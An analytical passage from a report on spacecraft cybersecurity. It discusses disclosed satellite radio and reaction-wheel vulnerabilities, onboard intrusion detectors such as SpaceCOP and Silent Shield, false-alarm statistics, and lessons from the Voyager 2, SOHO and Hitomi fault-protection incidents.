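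*Security of an In-orbit Satellite*, Bousquet's thesis on protecting data from malicious software in orbit, states that mission control has very few ways to see what such software is doing. This strengthens the case for a separate detector on board.

### Access that the owners granted

The three exercises are good evidence of what an attacker can do from inside a satellite's systems, but they provide little evidence of how easily one could get in. Thales had a legitimate account, inside information and a copy of the satellite to practise on. The contest teams attacked systems that the organisers had prepared for them. ESA points out that OPS-SAT is the only satellite on which it lets outside teams run software.

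Some commercial operators offer that kind of access. D-Orbit rents out computing capacity on ION and carries other companies' payloads. D-Orbit and the security company Anvil Secure recommend thorough checks on hosted payloads in a joint white paper, according to Oxford (2025) in *Anvil Secure and D-Orbit outline steps to advance satellite cybersecurity*. A hostile customer on such a vehicle would start with roughly the same access as the Thales team, but without the rehearsals or the host's help.

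The organisers' accounts of the exercises also omit the time between an intrusion and its detection, the share of attacks that a detector caught and the number of false alarms. Without those figures, the results can't show that an automatic response would have done better than waiting for a person.

### Ways in for an uninvited attacker

Studies of satellite equipment better indicate whether an outsider could get in. *Space Odyssey: An Experimental Software Security Analysis of Satellites*, whose results Willbold (2023) presented in *Houston, We Have a Problem*, examined the firmware, or built-in software, of ESTCube-1, Flying Laptop and OPS-SAT. The researchers found serious vulnerabilities in all three satellites, which often lacked proper protection against commands from unauthorised senders. Planta and colleagues note that someone without credentials could reach the control functions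 of OPS-SAT's radio, so fixing the main computer would still have left the radio exposed. The findings show that there were ways into OPS-SAT other than the Thales team's route, although three small research satellites are not a representative sample of everything in orbit.

In *SatBleed*, published in May 2026, Planta and colleagues analysed three suppliers' communication modules, which many missions share. The most serious flaw affects ground stations that use a radio from the Danish company GomSpace. By imitating a satellite, an attacker can get such a station to reveal the key that signs its telecommands, and can then sign commands that look genuine to the satellite.

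The researchers confirmed the flaw on equipment in their possession. They inferred the figure of 28 missions, which CYSAT also reported, from satellite signals recorded by SatNOGS, an open network of more than 400 ground stations. They identified 64 active missions that appeared to use the radio, and in 28 of these the signals suggested a vulnerable ground-station configuration for at least part of the time. The researchers attacked none of these missions.

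Planta and colleagues call 28 a lower bound because they left out missions whose encrypted or compressed signals they could not classify. That is reasonable if, as they assumed, operators were running the firmware available in April 2025 and using the supplier's own ground equipment. Any of the 28 missions with different equipment might be safe, so the true number could be lower or higher. An attacker would also need a suitable antenna, enough transmitting power and a pass in which to use the stolen key.

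A compromised radio is a difficult case for automatic defence. Switching it off would often leave operators with no way to send commands, and a faulty software update could cut the link permanently. None of the three radios in the study had a fallback that would withstand a deliberate attacker, and two did not verify their software when they started. Two of the suppliers, GomSpace and Endurosat, acknowledged the flaws and plan to address them in their next generation of modules. GomSpace also plans fixes for some current models.

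Planta and colleagues suggest having each device check the commands it carries out. A thruster, for example, could accept a signed command only once or only within a set period. This would limit the damage from a compromised computer elsewhere on the satellite without anyone having to detect the attack. They also propose timers that turn off a security feature in a controlled way if the operator loses access, so that a fault in the feature can't end the mission. However, an attacker who could jam the link for long enough might use the timer to remove the protection.

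A second disclosure in 2026 concerned a CubeSpace reaction wheel, which spins to turn a satellite without using fuel. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13743* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, credits Anthony Rose with reporting the flaw. The wheel's older firmware checks new software for accidental damage but does not verify who supplied it, so a person with physical access could install malicious software.

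The entry scores the flaw at 3.3 out of 10, and CubeSpace considers the practical risk low because nobody can exploit it remotely. That is fair for a wheel already in orbit, but before launch a wheel may pass through suppliers, integrators and test engineers, and any software they installed would go up with the satellite. This is the supplier problem that Avanzi describes. CubeSpace has added a cryptographic check to newer firmware, but customers have to turn it on.

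The wheel is easier to recover than the radios. Its bootloader, the small program that loads the main software, runs independently and can reload a clean copy from CubeSpace, so malicious software cannot disable the wheel permanently. Operators would still have to realise that the wheel's firmware, not a worn bearing, was causing the trouble.

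## Intrusion detectors on board: SpaceCOP and Silent Shield

To tell malicious firmware from a worn bearing, operators need to know what the spacecraft's software has been doing, but ordinary telemetry contains little about that. Two organisations have built onboard detectors to provide this information. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the US government, developed SpaceCOP with funding from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and released a free version at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026. The consulting firm Deloitte built Silent Shield, which went into orbit in March 2025 on the company's satellite, Deloitte-1. Both detectors raise alerts and leave the response to people, although their developers want to change that.

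### Why telemetry was not enough

Ernest Wong, who leads the DHS work, told a conference in November 2025 that the department had found an onboard "detection gap". Most detection relied on telemetry, and too many attacks don't show up in it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Cybersecurity Rules for Pentagon’s Commercial Satellite Vendors*. Via Satellite reports that Wong also argued that the more advanced automatic defences need a detector on the spacecraft to trigger them.

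*SpaceCOP* (Bailey and Tinney, 2026), the slides for the DEF CON talk, lists four ways an attack can escape a detector on the ground. The attack may happen between passes. The spacecraft may never send down the relevant records from its operating system. The damage may come faster than an operator can respond. The ground system may itself be the source of the attack, in which case even a fast, permanent link would not help much, as KA-SAT's operators found.

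Authentication has a similar limit, because it identifies the sender of a command but doesn't show that the command is safe. Bailey and Tinney's examples include a thruster firing outside its manoeuvre window and an exit from safe mode at an unexpected time. They want operators to check commands on the ground too, before the commands reach the antenna, so an onboard detector would be one of several.

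Telemetry is still useful, especially for satellites that are already flying. The Aerospace Corporation's telemetry-based detector, DARS, compares incoming data with a learned model of normal behaviour and serves several American weather satellites. An extension called SPARTEND matches the anomalies DARS finds to known attack methods and needs no change to the satellite, according to the company's *Aerospace’s SPARTEND Integrates Space-Cyber Threat Knowledge with Autonomous Detection*. The company credits DARS with early alerts to irregular patterns, but does not claim that any of them was an attack.

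### From an attack to a rule

SpaceCOP's rules come from SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's public catalogue of ways to attack a spacecraft. Engineers ran the catalogue's top 50 attacks against digital twins (detailed computer models of a satellite) and flat-sats (real spacecraft hardware set up in a laboratory). They found almost 200 behaviours in the logs that could point to an attack, Via Satellite reports. DHS published these indicators of behaviour in April 2025, according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS S&T launches Aerospace SPARTA framework* (2026).

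Security teams on Earth rely more on indicators of compromise, such as the digital fingerprint of a known piece of malware. A match is close to proof of an intrusion. Spacecraft defenders have few such fingerprints because operators have published little about attacks in orbit. An indicator of behaviour can point to an attack that nobody has seen before, but it is weaker evidence than such a match. Bailey and Tinney's examples include an unexpected write to the memory that a computer starts from and an unfamiliar program reading a cryptographic key.

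To turn an indicator into a rule, the developers start with a technique from SPARTA, describe what an attacker would do, work out how that would look on board, and find the data that would show it. They then write a rule that raises an alert with some context. The slides use an unexpected change in time as their example. An attacker might shift the spacecraft's clock by ten minutes so that stored commands run at the wrong moment. The indicator is a jump between successive time stamps that does not match the time that has passed. A rule could raise an alert if the two differ by more than, say, two seconds, and the context might include the spacecraft's mode and the last commands it received.

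SpaceCOP's monitors run in parallel, so a slow check of one does not hold up the others:

| What SpaceCOP watches | What raises an alert |
|---|---|
| Commands | Unknown message types, floods of messages, unexpected settings for sensors |
| Time | Unexpected time stamps |
| Files | A file added, changed or deleted in a critical directory |
| Memory, processor and storage | Memory or processor use above a set level, or too little free storage |
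| Programs | A new process starts |
| System calls | A program makes a suspicious request to the operating system |

A system call is a request that a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. SpaceCOP adds a module to the kernel to see these requests, because hostile code can rarely do much without them. The Thales team's upload to OPS-SAT looked harmless when it arrived, so a check on the file alone might have passed it. A detector would have had a better chance of catching its later move into the control layer, if somebody had written a rule that covered it.

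### An autoencoder for each type of message

Fixed rules do not catch everything, so SpaceCOP also includes an early version of a learned detector. It uses autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input into a few numbers and then try to rebuild the input from those numbers. An autoencoder that has learned from normal messages rebuilds normal messages well and unusual ones badly. If a message contains the values x₁ to xₙ and the network rebuilds them as y₁ to yₙ, a common measure of the error is

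E = (x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²

The software raises an alert if E is above a threshold.

Suppose a reaction wheel's messages give its torque and its change in speed, both scaled from 0 to 1, and the two normally rise and fall together. A message with a torque of 0.9 and a speed change of 0.1 is within the limits for both values. But the network has only learned combinations in which the two match, so it might rebuild both as 0.5. The error is then 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, compared with almost zero for a normal message. The individual errors also show operators which values were unusual, so they know where to start investigating.

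The developers train a separate autoencoder for each type of command and telemetry message, which Bailey and Tinney say makes the models simpler and more accurate. A thruster's messages have different fields and ranges from a wheel's, so a single network would have to learn every type at once. However, a network that examines one message at a time cannot recognise an attack made up of ordinary messages in an unusual order.

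The training data come from a script of normal behaviour that the developers run in the laboratory. A real spacecraft's behaviour will differ from the script and keep changing as batteries age and operators adopt new routines. In *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats*, Fayyaz, Yang and El-Khatib (2026) identify this shifting baseline as a main obstacle to intrusion detection on CubeSats, small satellites built from 10-centimetre units. They also describe an earlier CubeSat detector that learned from attacks on drones, whose traffic may look quite different from a CubeSat's. That detector was due to fly in late 2024, but they found no public confirmation that it did.

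Bailey and Tinney recommend adding real mission data to the baseline and letting it adapt during the mission. That should reduce false alarms as the spacecraft ages, but a patient attacker could change the spacecraft's behaviour slowly enough for the detector to accept each step as normal. Operators can also update SpaceCOP's models by uploading new files, so anyone who can replace a model could make the detector ignore an attack. A safer design would accept a new model only if it is signed with a key that operators keep outside their everyday control system.

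### Inside the flight software or beside it

The free version of SpaceCOP runs as an application inside NASA's core Flight System (cFS), an open-source framework that many missions use for flight software. It can read the messages that other applications exchange and send its own alerts in the same format, so a mission that already uses cFS can add it with fairly little work. But SpaceCOP shares a computer with the software it monitors, so an attacker who gains full control of that computer could switch off the detector or change its results.

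The other version is closed-source, and operators load it separately. It works with flight software other than cFS and runs in its own monitoring environment, which should keep it working for longer if an attacker takes over the flight software. Bailey and Tinney do not say whether that environment has its own processor. If it does not, an attacker who controls the shared operating system might still reach the detector. Missions that most need the detector to keep working during an attack will probably choose the closed version, but outside researchers can check only the open version's code.

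Software that operators can load after launch has a practical advantage, because nobody can add a new circuit board to a satellite in orbit. The Aerospace Corporation says that operators could also upload its earlier detector, the Watcher, to a spacecraft in orbit without much effect on the spacecraft's existing functions.

SpaceCOP writes its findings as machine-readable reports in STIX 2.1, a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats. Reports include the time and the spacecraft's location, but the developers have not settled what other evidence to add. Reports stay on board until the ground requests them, which suits a link that is often unavailable and always has other data to carry. Operators can see which reports exist and use contact time only for those that matter.

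Operators need to know when there are new reports to request. If a satellite sends reports only on request, an alert could sit in its memory for days. Including a count of new reports in routine telemetry would solve this and add a few bytes per pass. A compromised computer could falsify the count, so operators should also request the reports at regular intervals, even when the count is zero.

Bailey and Tinney write that SpaceCOP does not currently overwhelm a spacecraft's resources, but they give no figures for processor time, memory or power. Jacob Oakley of the security company Sixgen described such a failure to Kratos, in which an academic experiment had to stop almost immediately because its intrusion detector had filled the spacecraft's drive with logs. Capping the log's size would prevent this, but if new entries overwrite old ones, an attacker could trigger hundreds of harmless alerts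 to erase the record of a serious one.

### Starshield's flight on Slingshot-1

Before SpaceCOP, the Aerospace Corporation had another onboard detector, called Starshield (unrelated to SpaceX's satellite service of the same name). The company launched it in July 2022 as one of 19 experimental payloads on the Slingshot-1 CubeSat. The company's mission brochure, *Slingshot* (2022), describes Starshield as able to recognise new types of attack and intervene automatically to stop them spreading.

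*Space Vehicle Onboard Cyber Defense using AI/ML* (Cohen, 2022) explains the design. The flight software ran on one core of the satellite's main processor and Starshield on another, where it monitored commands and telemetry. A more powerful payload processor monitored traffic between the payloads and recorded every file change and every program that started. One model learned the usual order of commands. In Cohen's example, the network receives ten commands of five possible types and gives each type a probability, so a very unlikely command can raise an alarm. Unlike an autoencoder that checks commands one by one, such a model can detect ordinary commands in an unusual order.

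The simulated attack that the company described publicly took place on the ground before launch. At DEF CON 29, participants worked on an engineering model of the Slingshot payload. In one challenge, they had to find signs that an adversary had compromised the flight software and then trace the intruder through the payload's logs, according to the Aerospace Corporation. The exercise showed that people who knew there was an attack could find evidence of it in the logs, but it did not test whether the software would have raised an alarm unprompted.

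SpaceNews reported in April 2022 that the company planned to test Starshield in orbit for a year or two to show that it added security without interfering with flight control. A little over a year after launch, the payload operator David Hinkley told SpaceNews that Slingshot had been "a huge success". That article covers the common interface between payloads, the pointing system and a machine-learning camera, but does not mention Starshield. The satellite re-entered in September 2024, according to Nanosats Database's *Slingshot-1 Spacecraft*, which also refers to a 2023 conference paper with results from the mission.

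The company's accounts described here do not include how many attacks Starshield faced in orbit, the share it detected, its false-alarm rate or any example of an automatic intervention. The 2026 slides present prevention as the next big step after detection, which suggests that the brochure's claim described an ambition more than a proven function. Two years of detection in orbit could have produced the most useful public data in the field. Even without any attacks, the false alarms would have shown how often normal activity on a real spacecraft looks suspicious.

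### Silent Shield and its one-way link

Deloitte-1 is a 22-pound (10 kg) satellite that collects radio signals for paying customers and serves as a target for practice attacks. Its intrusion detector, Silent Shield, is an out-of-band monitor, meaning it is separate from the system it watches. It sits behind a one-way diode, which lets it receive data from the satellite but not send anything into the satellite's operating or payload software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Satellite Will Help Cyber Defenders Train to Stop Hackers in Orbit*. The National Space Facilities Control and Test Center's *Deloitte demonstrates technologies to protect satellites from cyber attacks* notes that even if malware infected Silent Shield, it could not use the detector to attack the satellite.

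This separation also protects the satellite from bugs in the detector. A bug in a detector inside the flight software might crash the computer that points the antenna, whereas a bug in one behind the diode should stop only the detector. But the diode cannot guarantee that the incoming data are accurate. Silent Shield can compare what several devices send if it reads traffic directly from the satellite's internal network, but if it depends on summaries from the main computer, anyone who controls that computer can send it false data.

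The magazine also does not explain how alerts leave a detector that cannot write to the satellite's software. They might travel over a dedicated radio or a limited connection to the main radio. Sending them through the main computer would let an attacker block them.

Deloitte prepared 20 attacks of increasing complexity and had run six by September 2025. In one of them, hostile software impersonated part of the payload on the satellite's internal network. Like most satellites, Deloitte-1 does not authenticate internal messages, so the other devices could not check who had sent a message. Silent Shield detected all six attacks and alerted ground controllers, according to Ryan Roberts, the Deloitte principal behind the project.

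Deloitte reported these results itself. It also built the detector, designed the attacks and put them on the satellite through its own ground network, so Silent Shield never had to detect a break-in from outside. Even if an independent team had chosen the attacks at random, six detections out of six would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%, at the 95% confidence level. The easier attacks came first, so the rate against difficult ones could be lower still.

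Roberts told the magazine that his team should keep running attacks until it found one that Silent Shield missed, and that partner organisations would then run their own, because "we don't want to be grading our own homework". He did not name the partners, whose attacks were due to begin about 60 days later. Neither Kratos' account of the project nor *Silent Shield*, Roberts' abstract for a conference talk on the lessons learned, contains an independent result or a false-alarm rate.

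Deloitte-1 was to be the first of nine satellites, and in September 2025 the company expected to launch the rest by about March 2027. With links between the satellites, Silent Shield could face attacks from a neighbouring satellite as well as from the ground. Deloitte also sends flight data to computers on Earth to train models of normal behaviour. At least for Deloitte's own satellites, this is better training data than a laboratory script provides. The company told Kratos that it planned to fly graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, to see whether the models could work in orbit.

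Later versions may respond automatically. Roberts suggested that they could turn off a payload, put it in safe mode or rotate the satellite, using only actions that people had approved beforehand. The one-way diode would make this difficult because it stops the detector from sending anything to the satellite. The designers would have to open a path back, which malware in the detector could use.

They could keep that path very narrow. A single wire to the payload's power switch, for instance, would let an infected Silent Shield turn the payload off but do nothing else, such as load new software into it. A path for turning the satellite would be harder to restrict, because the instruction has to reach the attitude control software, and a wrong instruction could point the solar panels away from the Sun.

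### One symptom, two explanations

A detector can correctly report unusual behaviour but mistake it for an attack. Bailey and Tinney describe an anomaly as "evidence, not attribution" and list several symptoms that have both innocent and hostile explanations. An unexpected change in the spacecraft's time could come from a drifting oscillator, a faulty satellite-navigation receiver, an operator's mistaken update or an attacker feeding the receiver false signals. Similarly, a sudden rise in processor or memory use could come from recovery after a fault, a program stuck in a loop or malware that exhausts the computer's resources.

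The surrounding events can help separate these cases. If the clock jumped a second after a scheduled update from the ground, a mistaken update is the most likely cause. If it jumped between passes, just after an unfamiliar program started, an attack becomes more plausible. The spacecraft's mode also matters, because a command that is routine during a manoeuvre may be dangerous in safe mode. Bailey and Tinney therefore recommend that rules account for the mode and mission phase, and that software check surprising readings against the laws of physics.

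Some responses are safe whether the cause is a fault or an attack. If a spacecraft's first clock disagrees with its orbit and its second clock agrees, it can switch to the second whether the first is broken or under attack. The distinction matters when a fault and an attack require different responses. Restarting a program may cure a fault, but it may also give malware another chance to load. Fault protection would tend to restart the program, while security software might keep it stopped and preserve its memory contents.

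### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Attacks on spacecraft are so rare that even an accurate detector will be wrong most of the time it raises an alert. Suppose a detector makes one check every second and wrongly reports an attack once in 100,000 checks. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the detector raises about 315 false alarms a year. If one real attack occurs in that year and the detector catches it, the share of alerts that are genuine is

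1 ÷ (1 + 315) ≈ 0.3%

An operator who investigates every alert will find 315 harmless events for each attack. If attacks come once in ten years, only 0.03% of alerts will be real. Twenty models of the same quality, each checking once a second, would raise about 6,300 false alarms a year, or 17 a day. A design with a separate autoencoder for every type of message therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate in each one.

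Combining signals can improve the result enormously if the signals are independent, meaning that a false alarm in one does not make a false alarm in the other more likely. The chance that two such detectors both give a false alarm in the same second is 1 in 100,000 multiplied by itself, or 1 in 10 billion. That amounts to one false alarm in about 317 years. In practice, an attack may trigger one detector several minutes before the other, so the software has to accept alerts that are some distance apart, which lets in more coincidences. The table assumes one attack a year that triggers both detectors:

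| When the software raises an alert | False alarms a year | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| One detector reports an attack | 315 | 0.3% |
| Both report within ten minutes of each other | 3.8 | 21% |
| Both report within one minute of each other | 0.4 | 73% |
| Both report in the same second | 0.003 | 99.7% |
| Both report in the same second, but 1% of one detector's false alarms also trigger the other | 3.2 | 24% |

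The last row is the most realistic warning, because spacecraft have many shared causes of false alarms and even a small overlap removes most of the gain. A restart after a radiation upset could raise processor use, start new processes and disturb the clock together, so alerts from those three monitors might be little more than one piece of evidence. A better pair of alerts would be an unexpected command in the flight software and a radio transmission received when no ground station had booked a pass, because a radiation upset is unlikely to cause both.

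Requiring two signals also means missing more attacks. If two detectors each catch 90% of attacks independently, only 81% of attacks trigger both. An attacker who can silence either detector escapes detection. Operators can limit this problem by requiring fewer signals for less disruptive responses. One signal could be enough to save extra data, while an action that interrupts the mission would need two or three signals that have little in common.

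### What small classifiers can detect

A detector must also fit on a spacecraft's modest computer. In *TinyML-Driven Cybersecurity for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Le, Tran and Le (2026) tested four small machine-learning models that sort radio signals into normal traffic and five kinds of attack. Each model takes as input a 64-by-64-point patch of a spectrogram, a picture of the signal's strength at each frequency over time.

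None of the data came from a real spacecraft. The researchers generated every signal from a mathematical model, in which the spacecraft receives a legitimate transmission, random noise and, in the attack cases, an added disturbance. They tested each classifier on 300 samples, 179 of them normal, and measured its speed on a small embedded processor:

| Model | Accuracy | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
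| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) | 94.0% | 0.07 ms |
| Support vector machine (a boundary as far as possible from both classes) | 94.3% | 0.10 ms |
| Small neural network | 94.7% | 0.10 ms |
| Random forest (a vote among 200 decision trees) | 95.0% | 7.3 ms |

Le and colleagues rule out the random forest as too slow for real-time use on board. That seems too strict for most of the attacks discussed so far. At one check a second, its 7.3 milliseconds per check would take up less than 1% of the processor's time, and the delay is trivial next to an oversight delay of hours. But the random forest gains very little accuracy, so a designer has little reason to choose the slower model.

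The models were less accurate than their average on two types of attack. They correctly classified only three or four of the 12 cases of payload manipulation, in which an attacker alters the mission's data, and roughly 70 to 75% of the 16 cases of a compromised ground station. Both attacks leave the radio signal almost unchanged, so a detector that examines only the signal has little evidence of them. This is a good reason to combine it with a monitor like SpaceCOP, which tracks what happens after a command arrives.

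At the precision reported, all four models separated normal traffic from attacks without error, confusing attacks only with other attacks. Yet in the signal model, payload manipulation adds almost nothing to normal traffic, so the two should be very hard to tell apart. The generated data may contain some other difference that the models learned and that a real attack would not have. Le and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

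The perfect score on normal traffic is also weak evidence that false alarms would be rare in service. With none in 179 samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, which at one check a second would mean more than 500,000 false alarms a year. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, researchers would need about 300,000 normal samples with no false alarms. A satellite could record that many in three and a half days, so the lack of real data is due more to access and willingness than to time.

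### From an alert to an action

Bailey and Tinney set out a ladder of six responses: log, alert, collect, restrict, isolate and recover. For the shifted clock, the spacecraft could log the jump, alert the ground and collect the commands that came before it. It could then restrict stored commands that depend on the time, isolate the navigation receiver and recover by restoring the clock from a protected source.

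The steps up to collecting leave the mission running, so a false alarm uses only some storage, power and contact time. At 5 kB per report, for example, 17 false alarms a day would take up about 71 of the 2,400 seconds that four ten-minute passes provide on a 9.6 kbit/s downlink. Restricting, however, changes what the spacecraft will do. If the software wrongly holds back stored commands, it might cancel a manoeuvre needed to avoid a collision.

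In their slides, Bailey and Tinney insist that spacecraft need to block malicious commands and switch to safe configurations automatically, without waiting for the ground. Bailey has held this position since at least 2019, when Bailey, Speelman and colleagues called for onboard systems that prevent intrusions as well as detect them. But Bailey and Tinney also say each mission must decide how much risk it will accept before any software blocks commands or quarantines files. They add that this is "easier said than done", and they expect machine learning to help choose the response to each indicator.

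These positions are compatible, but they leave most of the work to the operators. A communications company may accept an hour without service to stop a suspected attack, while the operator of a weather satellite may refuse to lose an hour of data during a hurricane. Kratos reports the concern that a defensive response to a false alarm could do more harm than the attack it was meant to stop. With 315 false alarms a year, a response that shut down a payload for an hour each time would interrupt service for a total of 13 days. With 3.8 false alarms, the total would be less than four hours.

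Some developers prefer to keep a person in the decision. The Southwest Research Institute used a simulated satellite based on a real mission to design an onboard detector for malicious commands, and paired the detector with a human-in-the-loop response. Human-in-the-loop response is reasonable for a satellite in constant contact, but much less so for one that may wait three hours for its next pass.

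Any automatic response also has to work with the fault protection already on board. The Aerospace Corporation's *On-board Intrusion Detection & Prevention*, an entry in SPARTA's list of countermeasures, requires integrating the two, and Bailey and Tinney give the same advice. Otherwise, security software might stop a suspicious program, fault protection might restart it because it had stopped, and this could repeat until the next pass.

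## Automatic recovery without the ground: Voyager 2, SOHO and Hitomi

Fault protection took drastic action on spacecraft without human approval long before anyone proposed automatic cyber defence, so its record is some evidence of what happens when a spacecraft acts alone. In 2023 a mistaken command cut off contact with the Voyager 2 probe, which already had an automatic recovery scheduled. In 1998 the operators of SOHO, a solar observatory, switched off a safety function that was working correctly and lost control of the spacecraft. In 2016 the Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi entered safe mode and broke apart.

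All three incidents were accidents. They can show whether an automatic response works with the settings actually on board and how well people decide during an emergency, but not how often such a response would defeat an attacker, who can watch it and try something else. They also give no success rate for fault protection in general, because a safe mode that works as planned rarely leads to a public inquiry.

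### How fault protection decides

A monitor reads a value, such as the battery voltage, at regular intervals and compares it with a threshold. Each reading beyond the threshold adds one to a persistence count, and a normal reading usually resets the count to zero. When the count reaches a set number, the software runs a response that engineers scripted in advance, such as switching to a backup unit. If that doesn't fix the problem, or the problem is too serious for a mild response, the spacecraft enters safe mode.

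The persistence count filters out noise. Suppose a monitor checks the voltage every second and one reading in 1,000 is wrong. A response that needed only one bad reading would run unnecessarily about 86 times a day. If it needed three in a row, and the errors were independent, it would run unnecessarily about once in 32 years, and the response to a real fault would start only two seconds later. But persistence doesn't help if a broken sensor repeats the same wrong value until the count is full.

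A command-loss timer checks whether the ground can still reach the spacecraft. It restarts each time the spacecraft receives a valid command. If it runs out, the software treats the lack of commands as a possible fault in the spacecraft's equipment and starts a recovery, which might switch to a backup receiver or another antenna, or turn the spacecraft towards Earth.

Suppose operators send at least one command a day and set the timer to seven days. If a receiver fails, the timer will run out six to seven days later. With two receivers and two antennas, there are three other combinations. If the spacecraft tries each for a day, it reaches the last one two days after the timer runs out. A shorter timer would restore contact sooner, but it could run out during a planned quiet period and interrupt a healthy mission.

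### Voyager 2's scheduled turn

On 21 July 2023, flight controllers meant to point Voyager 2's antenna slightly closer to Earth. They had found a wrong parameter in the command during a review and corrected it, but accidentally sent the old version, project manager Suzanne Dodd told Cosmos magazine. The antenna turned 2 degrees away from Earth. Because Voyager 2 was 19.9 billion km away, its antenna's aim missed Earth by about 695 million km, more than four times the distance from Earth to the Sun. The spacecraft could no longer receive ordinary commands or return data.

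Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna pointed at Earth, and the next reset was due on 15 October, according to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023). The reset runs on a schedule, so it did not depend on software detecting the mistake. If it worked, the mission would lose only 86 days of contact. Dodd was hopeful but said of the built-in checks that "you never know 100%", according to WVTF's *NASA loses contact with Voyager Two after a programming error on Earth* (2023).

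The ground team tried to restore contact before the scheduled reset. By 1 August, several antennas working together had picked up Voyager 2's carrier signal, which was too faint to carry data but showed that the spacecraft was still operating. The station in Canberra then used its most powerful transmitter to send a command to turn Voyager 2's antenna back towards Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and controllers had to wait 37 hours to learn whether it had worked. Data began to arrive on 4 August, two weeks after the mistake and 72 days before the reset was due.

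The scheduled reset made the shout an easy decision, because a failed attempt would have left the spacecraft no worse off. A scheduled turn could also undo a malicious pointing command, unless the attacker had deleted the turn or altered the data the spacecraft uses to locate Earth. The interval between resets has to suit the mission, because a low-orbit satellite with its solar panels facing the wrong way may have only hours before its battery runs flat.

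An onboard check could have stopped the mistake earlier by rejecting any command that pointed the antenna away from Earth. A spacecraft that sometimes turns its antenna away on purpose would need a more flexible rule, such as accepting the command only if a later one in the same sequence turns the antenna back.

### SOHO's operators and the two gyroscopes

SOHO watches the Sun from about 1.5 million km from Earth, a distance that a radio signal covers in five seconds. Its safe mode, Emergency Sun Reacquisition, used hard-wired circuits instead of the main computer to fire thrusters and keep the spacecraft facing the Sun, so that the solar panels had power.

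SOHO's emergency mode relied on gyroscopes that measured how fast the spacecraft was rolling. Gyro B triggered the mode if the roll became too fast, and Gyro A guided the thrusters during an emergency. Because gyroscopes wear out, operators stopped Gyro A when they did not need it. A software function was supposed to restart it whenever an emergency began.

The joint investigation board found no fault in SOHO itself (NASA/ESA, 1998). In February 1997, someone on the operations team had modified a command sequence to allow it to stop Gyro A, but had left out the step that re-enabled the gyro's automatic restart. Nobody used that option until 24 June 1998. That day, an error in another sequence left Gyro B on a setting that made it report 20 times the true roll rate. The changes had been tested on a NASA simulator one at a time but never all together, according to NASA's *Million Mile Rescue*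 (2013).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June, 23:16 | Gyro B's inflated reading triggers the emergency mode, and Gyro A does not restart |
| 25 June, 02:16 | Operators have corrected Gyro B and begin the return to normal control |
| 02:35 | Thrusters spin SOHO up, and Gyro B correctly triggers the emergency mode again |
| 03:53 | Operators switch off Gyro B |
| 04:35 | During a second attempt to recover, the thrusters start to spin SOHO up again |
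| 04:38 | SOHO points more than five degrees away from the Sun, which triggers the emergency mode a third time |
| 04:43 | Telemetry stops |

The thrusters fired because the computer applied a routine drift correction to Gyro A, which had stopped. A working gyroscope shows a slight rotation even when the spacecraft is still, so the computer subtracts this known drift from each reading. Because Gyro A read exactly zero, the subtraction produced a false rotation, which added up to roughly 0.15 degrees over 15 minutes. The computer fired thrusters to correct it and kept firing them because Gyro A still read zero.

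After the second emergency, operators saw that Gyro A reported no rotation while Gyro B reported a varying one. They wrongly concluded that Gyro B was faulty and switched it off, which removed the only automatic protection against a fast roll. Other telemetry could have revealed the mistake, because the thruster firings and changing Sun-sensor readings were inconsistent with a spacecraft that was not rotating.

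The operators also had a record of what had gone wrong. SOHO stored the last three sets of telemetry before each emergency. The written procedure required operators to check these and confirm that Gyro A was spinning before starting a recovery, but they did neither. The board concluded that checking Gyro A at any time in the five hours would have prevented the loss.

SOHO's designers had allowed for at least 48 hours in the emergency mode, so the operators had plenty of time to check, but they began the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. They were working through a compressed schedule without extra staff. One of the few SOHO experts was also comparing simulator results and answering a scientist's request about an instrument. The board thought the team had gained false confidence in March, when a similar shortcut set off a second emergency but did no lasting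 harm.

Waiting also carried some risk, because the emergency mode was unstable without Gyro A. But SOHO had stayed in that mode for three hours after the first trigger and was still facing the Sun, so its operators had time to check a gyroscope. They acted before they had found the cause of the trouble, whereas staff at KA-SAT took too long to find it. A short human decision time, H, reduces the oversight delay, but it helps only if the decision is right.

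Recovering SOHO took far longer than losing it. Soon after contact ended, ESA reported that its solar panels were probably getting too little sunlight to produce power, but that SOHO's movement around the Sun might bring more light onto them within weeks. On 23 July the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent radar pulses towards SOHO, and a 70-metre dish picked up the echo. The spacecraft responded to a radio signal on 3 August and returned telemetry five days later. Engineers gradually thawed its frozen fuel and turned it back towards the Sun on 16 September, 83 days after the loss (ESA, *SOHO pointing at the Sun again*, 1998).

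By December all the instruments were working, but SOHO no longer had a spare roll gyroscope, according to ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998). The ground team had saved the mission by working slowly and testing each step, which they could do partly because nobody else was sending commands to SOHO during those weeks.

### Hitomi's false rotation

Hitomi flew about 575 km above Earth, and its main control station in Japan could reach it only five times a day. On 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch, operators commanded it to turn towards a new target. Contact ended at 03:13 Japanese time, nine minutes before the turn was due to finish, so they could not check the result.

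JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the Japanese space agency's account of the loss, reconstructs what probably happened next. Hitomi's software estimated the error in its gyroscopes by comparing them with a star tracker, a camera that uses the stars to work out which way the satellite is pointing. After a turn, the software reset this estimate, which made it jump briefly to a high value until new star-tracker data brought it down. This time the tracker lost its stars almost at once, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour. The software therefore calculated that the motionless satellite was rotating, and by using the reaction wheels to stop this rotation, it made Hitomi rotate.

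The tracker found its stars again within minutes and measured the true direction, but the software rejected any star-tracker reading that differed from its estimate by more than 1 degree. The error in that estimate grew by 21.7 degrees an hour, so it passed the limit in less than three minutes. From then on, the software rejected the data that could have corrected the estimate.

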